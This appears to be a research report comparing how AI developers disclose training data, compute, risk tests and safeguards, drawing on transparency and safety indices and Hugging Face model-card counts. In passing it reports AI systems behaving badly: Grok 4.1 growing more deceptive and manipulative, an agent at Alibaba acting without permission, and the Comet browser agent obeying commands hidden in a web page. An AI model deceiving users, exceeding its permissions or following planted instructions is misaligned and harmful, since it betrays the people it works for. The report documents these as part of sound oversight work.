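Scores were much higher for acceptable use policies and terms of use, which every company publishes. Companies have their own reasons to publish terms of use, which help them defend themselves in court, as Wan and colleagues point out.

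### Test results

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities at release. Only four (AI21, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) did the same for risks. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good ability scores help to sell a model, while a published risk could be used against the company in a lawsuit.

The timing rule also keeps the number down. To earn the point, a company must test for risks before release and publish the results when the model comes out. DeepSeek's safety report on R1 appeared eight months after the model, too late to count. The indicator records only whether a company published results on time; expert reviews of safety practice assess the quality of the tests.

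No company adequately disclosed train-test overlap, the extent to which its training data contained the questions or answers from the tests. A model trained on test material can score well from memory, so without this information readers can't tell how much of a benchmark score reflects ability. Few companies published the code and prompts needed to rerun their tests. AI21 and IBM did so for ability tests, and only IBM did so for risk tests.

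### Frontier labs and follower developers

The three frontier labs and the ten followers have the same mean score, 40.7, but the followers' mean combines three very high scores with several very low ones. IBM, Writer and AI21 outscored every frontier lab; Amazon outscored only one of them, OpenAI; and the other six followers scored below all three. The median score was 31.5 for the followers and 41 for the frontier labs.

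The result also depends on how one classifies Meta and xAI. If they count as leading developers, the leading group's mean falls to 33.4 and the other eight companies average 45.3. Reclassifying two companies can create this gap of about 12 points because the index covers only 13 companies and IBM's score is a large outlier.

Scores by topic are more informative. The table gives the percentage of available points earned on selected topics. The group averages are calculated from the scores that Wan and colleagues report.

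| Topic | All 13 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | IBM, Writer, AI21 | DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of training data | 15 | 0 | 47 | 20 |
| Usage data | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0 |
| Computing power | 26 | 4 | 74 | 26 |
| Impact | 29 | 24 | 81 | 5 |
| How the company acquired data | 31 | 22 | 83 | 22 |
| Risks | 32 | 47 | 67 | 13 |
| Safeguards in the model | 37 | 67 | 60 | 7 |
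| Basic model information | 38 | 8 | 83 | 75 |
| Acceptable use policy | 69 | 80 | 80 | 53 |

The frontier labs publish a good deal about risks and safeguards but very little about how they build their models. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba describe the model's size and design but say little about its risks or safeguards. The overall score doesn't show this difference, because a point for naming the company's web crawler counts as much as a point for testing the model's risks. Someone worried about misuse might reasonably prefer OpenAI's documentation (35 points) to AI21's (66).

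The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks and so, unlike most consumers, wants to know about the model's data and testing. IBM's advertising appeals to this concern by contrasting Granite with models trained on pirated data. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* describes transparency as a guiding principle from the start, though IBM has an interest in saying so because it has a score of 95 to promote.

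Selling to businesses does not by itself explain a high score, since Amazon also counts as business-focused and scored 39. Wan and colleagues classify a company as business-focused if it offers its model to programmers but has no consumer app in Google's app store.

### Why open weights do not mean open documentation

Companies with open-weight models are not necessarily more transparent than those with closed ones, though people often use "open" and "transparent" interchangeably. The five companies with open-weight flagship models average 50 points, against 34.9 for the eight with closed ones, but IBM and AI21 account for the whole advantage. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average about 30, and their models are far more influential than IBM's or AI21's. The median score is 32 for open-weight companies and 37 for closed ones.

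A developer that releases a model's weights also has to disclose its size and architecture, because anyone who downloads the model needs those details to run it. All five open-weight companies earned at least three of the four points for basic model information, while six of the eight closed companies earned none. The files don't show where the training data came from, how much energy the training used or whether anyone tested the model for dangerous abilities. The developer has to document those separately, and nobody needs them to run the model.

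Usage information is even harder for these companies to collect, because anyone can run a downloaded model without telling its developer. A company may earn points for acknowledging this gap. IBM and Writer both explained that they lack information from the businesses that deploy their models, and both scored well on usage data, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba earned no points for it.

Alibaba and DeepSeek, the two Chinese companies, received the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators. Both may disclose slightly more than their scores reflect. American companies score higher on average than the rest, mainly because of the downstream indicators, where information in other languages may be harder to find. A Chinese-speaking team member ran an extra search for both companies, but Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed material. They also acknowledge that some indicators are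 based on Western assumptions, for instance about how a company works with its government.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a similar gap a year later. Of sixteen notable open releases, none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires for open-source AI. Fuller releases exist, such as one Mozilla describes from a Swiss public consortium, which published its model's weights, data and training code. The index could not have included it because Wan and colleagues score only companies. This leaves out universities and nonprofits, which have the least commercial reason for secrecy.

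### Did transparency really fall in 2025?

The team rewrote most of the index between the 2024 and 2025 editions. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were revised, and nine were unchanged. Many of the revisions made points harder to earn. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for after the initial training. Nobody has scored the 2025 models on the old indicators, so the effect of these changes on scores is unknown.

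The list of companies also changed. The mean score of the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49, which accounts for about a third of the 17-point drop in the overall mean. Some of that third must be due to the stricter indicators. The rest of the drop comes from the change in companies. The four new ones (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5, which lowered the overall mean from 49 to 40.69, and five companies that had scored above average in 2024 were no longer included.

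Companies that wrote their own reports also scored higher. In 2025, the seven that did so averaged 54.1 points, while the six that did not averaged 25.0. All 14 companies in the 2024 edition had written their own reports. According to Stanford CRFM, the share of contacted companies that agreed to take part fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Among companies that wrote their own reports, the mean score fell from 58 to 54.

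Those seven had also submitted reports in 2024, and as a group they lost less than two points on a harder test. Five of them scored lower, but gains at IBM and Writer offset large losses at Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025, lost 5 and 37 points respectively. The evidence for an industry-wide decline is weaker than it appears from the two headline numbers. The clearest change is that fewer companies were willing to answer the questions.

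### What companies stopped disclosing

Some of the decline is unrelated to the method. The best evidence comes from comparing a company's answers to the same question in different years.

AI21's omissions are striking because it ranks so high. In Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024), the company reported that it had trained its Jurassic-2 model on 1.2 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) with 6 × 10²³ FLOPs of computation, using 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy. For Jamba 1.6 in 2025, it gave none of these figures. When asked for the size of the training data, it gave the size of the model. When asked for energy use, it pasted in a paragraph about its cloud providers' sustainability programmes. The same paragraph had scored zero in 2024 under a different indicator.

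AI21 also disclosed more about the people who prepared its training data. In 2024 it did not say where they lived or what they earned. In 2025 it reported using an in-house team in Israel, with salaries of $60,000 to $150,000.

Wan and colleagues found other losses:

- **OpenAI** named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power in 2024 and named nobody in 2025. Its GPT-4 system card described how it caught and banned people who broke its use policy, while the o3 system card has much less on the subject.
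- **Meta** had listed the kinds of harmful request that Llama 2 should refuse. It published no such list for Llama 4, and no technical report.
- **Mistral** had entered an open-weight model in 2024. Its 2025 flagship was closed, which removed the point for open weights and much of what outsiders could learn about the model.

A few of the listed regressions are debatable. For example, Meta lost the point for hardware because it no longer gave the number of chips it used. But it still published the type of chip and the total chip-hours, 7.38 million, which are more useful than the number of chips for estimating how much computation Llama 4 took.

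### Who declined, and why

Ten of the 23 companies the team contacted were not in the final index. Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not respond. 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. Wan and colleagues do not name the tenth. They report three of the reasons without saying which company gave each one. One company did not consider itself an AI developer. Another thought this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest scorers also sell to businesses. A third said its team was too busy.

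Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere refused to take part, but all three publish model cards and might have scored well or badly. The team did not write reports on them, so the index does not cover some of the largest follower developers.

Companies that did engage gave reasons for withholding particular facts. Anthropic answered 27 indicators with the same sentence, which describes the information as proprietary. Google argued more specifically that figures for computing power, combined with details of a model's design and data, could help competitors work out its methods, and that details about training data could help attackers corrupt that data. It also cited the lack of a standard way to measure environmental impact.

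### How much of the score is effort?

One objection to the index is that companies earn points for the work they put into it, and Wan and colleagues accept much of this. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that had written their own reports scored. Some questions, such as how many staff work in each part of the model team, concern facts that a company would be unlikely to publish unless asked.

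Companies also learn how to answer the index's questions. In 2025 the team supplied a sample answer for each indicator, and IBM copied the format of nearly all of them. AI21's description of its synthetic data matches the sample word for word, with "Jamba 1.5" and "Jamba 1.6" in place of "model X" and "model Y". The description may well be accurate, but an answer like that is weaker evidence of how a company ordinarily documents its models.

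To separate effort from openness, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether the company has released its model's weights or published a change log. Companies that wrote reports earned 4.6 of these six points on average, and those that did not earned 3.5. This gap is much smaller than the two-to-one gap in total scores, but it suggests that companies willing to write a report are somewhat more open in general. The three highest scorers also widen the gap in total scores. The other four companies that wrote reports average 36.5, and Anthropic scored higher than all four without writing its own report, though its staff replied at length to the draft scores.

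A high score is therefore good evidence that a company will answer detailed questions in public, but weaker evidence about what a customer will find in its model card. Wan and colleagues observe that model cards and technical reports often omit basic facts about the model.

The researchers also have ties to some of the companies. CRFM and its parent institute have partnerships with Google and IBM, and Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues say that the partnerships did not affect the scores and that Klyman had left the project by the time he joined Google.

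### Company choice and commercial pressure

Wan and colleagues conclude that companies' own priorities explain the scores better than industry-wide pressures do. Their main evidence is how widely the scores differ. On computing power, IBM and Writer earned every point while Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Midjourney earned none, so at least some companies can disclose this information. They add that gaps this wide exist in every large upstream topic even without IBM. That is true of computing power and of how companies acquired their data, but not of the properties of the data. The next-best company on that topic, Writer, scored 40%, so only IBM has shown that a company can disclose nearly everything about it and stay in business.

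IBM may also have had less to lose from disclosure. It spent about $10 million on Granite 3 8B, and Meta used nearly nine times as many chip-hours on Llama 4 as IBM used on its final training run. Wan and colleagues note that the models thought to have used the most computing power belong to the companies that disclose the least about it. They also acknowledge that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies see their computing resources as a competitive advantage. A company with a cheaper model and licensed data has less reason to withhold either kind of information.

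The larger companies had similar results, which also suggests shared pressures. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and all scored between 31 and 46. Anthropic and OpenAI had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. Regulation might change that, but it had hardly begun to when the team scored the companies. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for AI scored slightly higher, but the code was too new to be the cause.

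OpenAI's record suggests that choice and commercial pressure together shape what a company discloses. In August 2025 it published the chip-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone, including competitors, could download for free. It disclosed nothing about computing power for o3, the closed flagship that the index scored, though it was free to publish that figure too.

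## Reviews of what follower companies publish about safety

The transparency index records whether a company published the results of its risk tests at release. Other reviewers have read the documents to judge what the tests covered and how good they were. By mid-2026 the three frontier labs and Meta were publishing detailed accounts of their dangerous-capability evaluations, while most other large developers published little or nothing about theirs.

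### The AI Safety Index

The broadest of these reviews is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

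Two of the domains relate most directly to documentation. Risk Assessment covers dangerous-capability evaluations, external testing, and rewards for people who report flaws. Information Sharing covers a company's system prompts, its description of how its model should behave, its incident reporting, and its part in debates about regulation. The overall score averages all six domains, on a scale where a C is worth 2.0.

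| Company | Model reviewed | Risk Assessment | Information Sharing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | C+ | B− | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ | B− | 2.01 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | F | D | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | F | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | D− | D | 0.65 |
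| DeepSeek | V4 | F | D− | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | F | D− | 0.33 |

The frontier labs get the same grade on Risk Assessment, Meta is one letter grade below them, and no other company scores above a D−. Meta is well ahead of DeepSeek here, although Wan and colleagues had scored the two companies one point apart in the transparency index, when Meta's entry was Llama 4.

The overall score is a poor measure of documentation. Z.ai finished ahead of xAI even though xAI had published more test results. The main reason is that reviewers failed xAI in the Current Harms domain over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. The Information Sharing domain also covers more than documentation, including whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus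 that it is safe.

The grades also depend on what each reviewer thinks is important. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, and not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C+ reflects agreement or a wide split, and they can't recalculate the result using their own priorities.

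Another problem is that the lowest grade combines two separate findings. For Risk Assessment, an F means "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." A company that publishes no tests may or may not have controlled the harm, and the scale has no grade for "unknown". The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

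The evidence sheets are more useful than the grades for studying documentation. The institute's staff wrote these summaries for the reviewers, listing what each company had disclosed under each indicator.

### What six companies reported about dangerous capabilities

The sheets cover one leading model from each company and five kinds of risk. The six companies outside the frontier labs reported the following.

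| Risk | Meta | xAI | Z.ai | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High before safeguards, moderate or lower after | Test scores, no risk level | No details of any test | Nothing |
| Cyberattacks | Moderate | Test scores, no risk level | One benchmark score, as a sign of ability | Nothing |
| Automated AI research | Moderate or lower | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
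| Deception and sabotage | Moderate or lower | Test scores, no risk level | Nothing | Nothing |
| Manipulating people | Nothing | Covered with deception | Nothing | Nothing |

Meta's reporting has changed the most. For Llama 4, according to the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 sheet, Meta said experts had designed tests of whether the model could help attackers use biological or chemical weapons, but gave no methods, scope or conclusion. For Muse Spark it published a long safety report with all three. Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would substantially help someone acquire or make such weapons, so it rated the risk high and described the safeguards that reduced it. It also named eight outside organisations that had tested the model or advised on the tests. Their work finished before Meta's staff began using Muse Spark widely. In this respect Meta did better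 than OpenAI, a frontier lab, where outside testers of GPT-5.5 finished only after broad internal use had begun.

xAI published scores for Grok 4.1 on tests of biology, chemistry, hacking and deception. It has a safety framework, but it did not state which level of risk the model fell into, so readers had to interpret the scores themselves. Some of them were unflattering, since Grok 4.1 had become more deceptive and more manipulative. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in the assessment, which included nothing on whether the model could speed up AI research. The sheet relies on a card from November 2025. xAI released a much fuller one, for Grok 4.6, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

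Z.ai confirmed that the version of GLM-5 it released was the one that had gone through its final safety tests, but it did not describe the tests or give the results. The winter sheet has the same confirmation for GLM-4.6, also without details. Z.ai published a score of 43.2% for GLM-5 on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Anthropic uses the same benchmark to assess the risk of cyberattacks, but Z.ai presented its score as an achievement and drew no conclusion about risk.

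The institute found no dangerous-capability evaluations for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. DeepSeek's record had not changed since R1, whose safety report in *Nature* also lacked one. Alibaba is more open than its row in the table suggests. Reviewers praised it for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and for how it handled an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. But it had published no tests of how much Qwen 3.5 Max could help someone cause severe harm.

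The frontier labs' documentation also has gaps. None of the nine companies ran a controlled trial of how much its reviewed model helps people do something dangerous, though Anthropic had run one for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. None reported hiring independent experts to check its evaluations. OpenAI reported no tests of manipulation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers of frontier models rarely publish results on benchmarks for responsible AI, a field that includes fairness and privacy.

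### Ten questions about two models

A comparison of two models from the first half of 2026 shows the gap in more detail. Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5 were then the reviewed flagships of Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai develops open-weight models and had the highest overall score of the three Chinese companies. The answers below come from the Future of Life Institute's sheets, which draw on Anthropic's system card, Z.ai's technical report and both companies' replies to the questionnaire.

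| Did the company report... | Claude Opus 4.7 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| tests for help with biological or chemical weapons? | Yes, including sessions with nine biologists and two chemists | No details |
| tests for cyberattacks? | Yes, including an attack on a simulated company network | Only a score for ability |
| tests for automating AI research? | Yes | No |
| tests for deception or sabotage? | Yes | No |
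| tests for political manipulation? | Yes, on voter suppression and polarisation | No |
| a conclusion measured against its own published threshold? | Yes, for weapons and AI research | No, and it has no safety framework |
| results for a version without trained refusals? | Yes | No |
| outside testing before release? | Yes, by the UK AI Security Institute | No, it commissioned none |
| a controlled trial with human participants? | No | No |
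| an independent check of its own evaluations? | No | No |

Anthropic gets eight yeses and Z.ai gets none. A yes means only that Anthropic reported the test, and some of the results were not reassuring. Anthropic could not be sure whether Opus 4.7 had crossed its lower threshold for weapons, as with Claude Sonnet 5. It rated the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as very low, but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. The outside testing was also not reported fully independently, because Anthropic wrote its own summary of the UK institute's findings.

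Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute, in response to a questionnaire, that it had commissioned no outside tests before release. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not return the questionnaire, so nobody can say whether outsiders tested their models. Z.ai deserves some credit for this answer, because an explicit no is more informative than a blank, even though it looks no better in a table.

GLM-5 may need less testing because it is a weaker model, but Z.ai would need to publish tests to show that. Any gap in capability may also not last. Casper, O'Brien and 20 co-authors cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only six to twelve months. A follower that skips a test today may soon release a model as capable as the one that led a frontier lab to run that test.

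### Safeguards for open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models can't withdraw a release once people have copied it, so what they do beforehand matters more. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) checked what developers had reported about five kinds of safeguard that matter especially for open weights.

They took the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that released foundation models in 2025, and read the technical report or model card for each one's most popular model from that year. They added six image and video generators that earlier researchers had linked to deepfakes.

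| Safeguard | Language models mentioning it (of 10) | Image and video models (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data so that the model learns less harmful material | 6 | 2 |
| Training the model to resist harmful modification | 0 | 0 |
| Testing how the model behaves after harmful modification | 1 | 0 |
| Staged deployment: giving limited access first and watching for problems before releasing the weights | 0 | 0 |
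| Provenance methods: ways to identify a model and trace what it came from | 0 | 0 |

Only OpenAI's gpt-oss had modification tests, and the company published a separate paper for that model. No developer mentioned staged deployment or provenance methods. Provenance methods would help anyone studying derivative models, because Hugging Face's base model field relies on what the uploader or the upload software enters. Researchers are working on methods that could identify a model's parent from its weights.

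Frontier labs do not always document their safeguards more fully than followers do. On training-data safeguards, IBM wrote a dedicated section for Granite, and Microsoft and NVIDIA each wrote a paragraph. Google earns a C+ for Risk Assessment with Gemini, but it wrote only one to three sentences for Gemma 3, an open-weight model, about as much as Alibaba wrote for Qwen3. DeepSeek, LG and Z.ai wrote nothing.

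Casper and colleagues counted how much each developer wrote without judging its quality, and they say the table is not a scorecard. Some of the paragraphs they counted describe later safety training rather than the selection of the original data. They left out the separate filter models that Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have published, because a filter is not part of the model itself. They offer three possible reasons for the blanks: developers do not use these safeguards, use them without reporting it, or lack methods that work well enough.

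The last explanation is plausible for some of the empty rows. Researchers working on these problems report that training methods meant to resist modification keep failing under determined testing, and that tracing models across the whole of Hugging Face isn't yet practical. The explanation is less plausible for staged deployment, because a simple version, such as a trial with selected users, needs no new technology. It is also less plausible for dangerous-capability evaluations, because methods clearly exist. Several companies run these tests regularly, and some are public benchmarks that anyone can use.

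### The promises of 2024

Many of these companies had promised to do more. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares two sets of commitments. One is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to identify red lines for dangerous capabilities and to plan what they would do if a model crossed one, which in practice means writing a safety framework. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI signed, and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, was the only Chinese signatory.

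In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed a domestic counterpart, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer finds the wording so similar in places that the Seoul text probably inspired it. Both sets of signatories promised to have testers look for severe threats, to be open about what their most advanced models can and can't do, and to set up internal bodies responsible for safety. The Chinese text covers data security and open-source releases in more detail, and its main omission is the Seoul text's red lines.

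According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published safety frameworks by June 2026, but Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had not. Z.ai's failure is the clearest, because it signed the Seoul commitments and still had no framework two years later. Reviewers gave all four companies a little credit for having signed relevant commitments, although one reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

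The signatories that did publish frameworks have not fully kept every promise, and a framework can meet the pledge to publish while committing a company to very little. Reviewers found that few of the thresholds are quantitative, so outsiders can't easily tell when a model has crossed one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened earlier pledges to pause development if a model became too dangerous, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. xAI's framework has no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that has crossed a threshold.

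It is harder to say whether DeepSeek has kept its commitments. The Chinese commitments do not include red lines, so lacking a framework doesn't break them. They do include openness with governments and the public about risks. DeepSeek's safety report on R1 provided some of this openness, but the institute found nothing comparable on dangerous capabilities for V4.

### Reporting to regulators instead of the public

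The Chinese companies' best defence is that they report to the state, and that Western reviewers mistake a different system for a lack of safety work. The Future of Life Institute took this argument seriously and gave its graders a summary of Chinese law. National rules require companies to register their algorithms with the authorities, assess security before launch and keep records of where training data came from. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. A company under such rules has less need to publish voluntary promises, and it may have told officials much that it has not made public.

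However, the defence is weaker for the tests at issue here. According to the same summary, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI or sets out how to assess them. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons among the dangerous capabilities of large models, but its more specific testing clause covers only cyberattacks. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, has said that the rules for frontier AI do not require regular adversarial testing and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. Chinese regulators may therefore have thorough files on content and data security but no test results for biological weapons. The defence also does not apply to Mistral, a European company whose sheet is as empty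 as DeepSeek's.

A little of the official testing is public. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, announced the 2024 commitments. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, summarises tests that CAICT released in July 2025 on the safety and security of coding models. CAICT tested fifteen models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek.

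| CAICT's rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT withheld the names behind most of its results. DeepSeek had two models in the test and two models were rated high risk, but readers can't tell whether both, one or neither of those were DeepSeek's. The table shows that most such models have problems, but it doesn't help someone choose between Qwen and GLM. In another result, harmful output from "a domestic reasoning large model" rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it, and ChinAI doesn't name that model either. CAICT did name DeepSeek-R1 in one joint test with the company Ant Group, reporting that 6% of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories.

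These results show that a state-affiliated body examines Chinese models and finds faults, so a blank in a Western reviewer's table doesn't prove that nobody has tested the model. But a hospital in Brazil that downloads Qwen can't see CAICT's files, and neither can a researcher who wants to check whether "medium risk" is a fair rating. CAICT invited companies to register for a new round in June and July 2026, and promised certificates and published results. If it names only the models that pass, outsiders still won't be able to tell which ones failed.

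Western companies keep some results private too. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some findings by US and British government testers stay internal, and that it must approve the publication of any pre-release results. The difference is that OpenAI also publishes a system card, which outsiders can question.

### What companies publish after release

A safety report written at launch can't cover what people later do with the model. The nonprofit Partnership on AI examined this later use in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), for which it read more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. The report covers thirteen organisations, including all three frontier labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, according to *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026).

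The Partnership rated progress separately for "practice leaders" and for the rest of the field:

| Practice | Leaders | Rest of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about usage | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Supporting research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

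The summary describes the rest of the field's progress on usage as both "limited" and "moderate", so the size of the gap with the leaders is uncertain. The gap on incidents is clearer. On the other two practices, the followers match the leaders, but only because the leaders' own progress is moderate. The ratings are also broad, and a single word for a group of companies can hide large differences between them.

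Partnership on AI found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. For example, companies report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, but the public doesn't know how often other kinds of misuse occur. The Partnership also notes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private channels, which suggests that the Chinese arrangement may be less unusual than it looks.

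Developers of open-weight models have a practical excuse for reporting less about their models' effects, since they can't observe how people use downloaded copies. The Partnership found that guidance for reporting on these effects is hard to put into practice, and that developers report less as a result.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compared developers' own evaluations with those by outsiders. It found that developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Academics and nonprofits covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but outsiders can't supply details such as where training data came from or what a model cost to build. Interviews for the study showed that developers often give these disclosures low priority unless they help to sell a product or satisfy a regulator.

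### Agents built on other companies' models

Many companies release no model of their own and build products on someone else's. A growing number sell AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks such as booking travel or updating a customer database. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They looked for 45 pieces of public information about each agent, eight of them about safety.

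The researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, or 56%. Agents for businesses had the largest share of blanks (66%), followed by agents that operate a web browser (60%) and chat assistants (44%). The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Developers published ability scores for nine agents, often without any safety results. The researchers call safety disclosure "dangerously lagging" in a University of Cambridge press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

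Only four of the 30 agents, all from frontier labs, had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Claude Code was the only agent with information under all eight safety headings, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information under one. Of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, Staufer and colleagues credit only Z.ai's with a safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai had none. They may disagree because Staufer and colleagues also looked for broader "trust" frameworks.

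The researchers read public material and did not test the agents. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30. Some fields may therefore be blank because the researchers missed documents, especially for companies that publish in languages other than English and Chinese.

Most of these agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, but the frontier lab's system card covers only part of the risk, because what an agent does also depends on the tools it can use, what it remembers and when it must ask permission. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, gives the user little chance to step in while it carries out tasks. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself and no outside testing arranged by the company. In 2025, security researchers discovered that Comet could take commands from text hidden in a web page.

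HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, lets customers assemble agents that run on OpenAI's models. It reports that a security firm tried to break into its system, but gives no method or results. Like many business suppliers, it relies on certificates of compliance with data-security standards, which cover little of how an agent behaves. Customers choose what each agent may do and whether a person must approve its actions, but they can't inspect the model. HubSpot can't foresee every way they will use the agents. OpenAI wrote its card for the underlying model without knowledge of HubSpot's system or what customers would build on it, so a customer who wants an account of the whole agent has to piece it together.

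## Counting model cards across Hugging Face

The reviews of company reporting cover a few dozen developers at most. Hugging Face hosted 2,669,509 public models on 28 February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). That is too many to read individually, so researchers use software to download the cards and count them. In the latest full count, from December 2025, about two thirds of models had a card, up from about two fifths in 2022, but the number without one also rose, from about 43,000 to about 754,000.

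### Six counts

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found non-empty cards for 21,902 of the 55,280 models on the site on 4 July 2022, or 39.62%. Dataset cards were rarer, with 1,925 for 6,758 datasets. Three months later, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) counted the repositories that contained a README.md file, which the site displays as the card. The paper gives the share as 44.2%, but its own figures (32,111 of 74,970) give 42.8%.

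By 2025 the site was about 25 times as large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found cards for 67.04% of about 1.86 million models. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) started from the site's contents on 22 December 2025, and downloading the files took almost 18 days. It found no README.md for 753,881 of 2,305,649 models, so 67.3% had one.

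Other researchers have counted cards only for models selected by likes or downloads. Schölzel's *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub* (2024) covers repositories with at least three likes, and Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models.

| Source | Date of the data | Models covered | What counted as a card | Share with a card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oreamuno and colleagues | 4 July 2022 | All 55,280 | A card with some content | 39.62% |
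| Liang and colleagues | 1 October 2022 | All 74,970 | A README.md file | 42.8% |
| Schölzel | Up to 30 September 2023 | Those with at least three likes | A README.md file | Just under 90% |
| Laufer and colleagues | 2025 | All, about 1.86 million | Any card text, however short | 67.04% |
| Bajcsy and Keyrouz | 22 December 2025 | All 2,305,649 | A README.md file | 67.3% |
| Chae and colleagues | 11 January 2026 | The 500 most downloaded | A card "in any form" | 99.6% |

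### Why the results range from 40% to almost 100%

Most of the variation comes from which models were counted. The last two counts in the table are only three weeks apart, but one gives 67.3% and the other 99.6%. The second covers 500 models, about 0.02% of the site, so their cards barely affect the overall share.

In samples that Bajcsy and Keyrouz drew from their own data, more popular models were more likely to have a card. They first ranked the models by downloads and picked every 100,000th. Eight of the resulting 24 models had no card. They then picked 100 models with between one and 100,000 downloads, taking 20 from each of five bands so that heavily used models made up more of the sample. Eight of these had no card. All 39 models in a third sample, of the most downloaded and most liked, had one.

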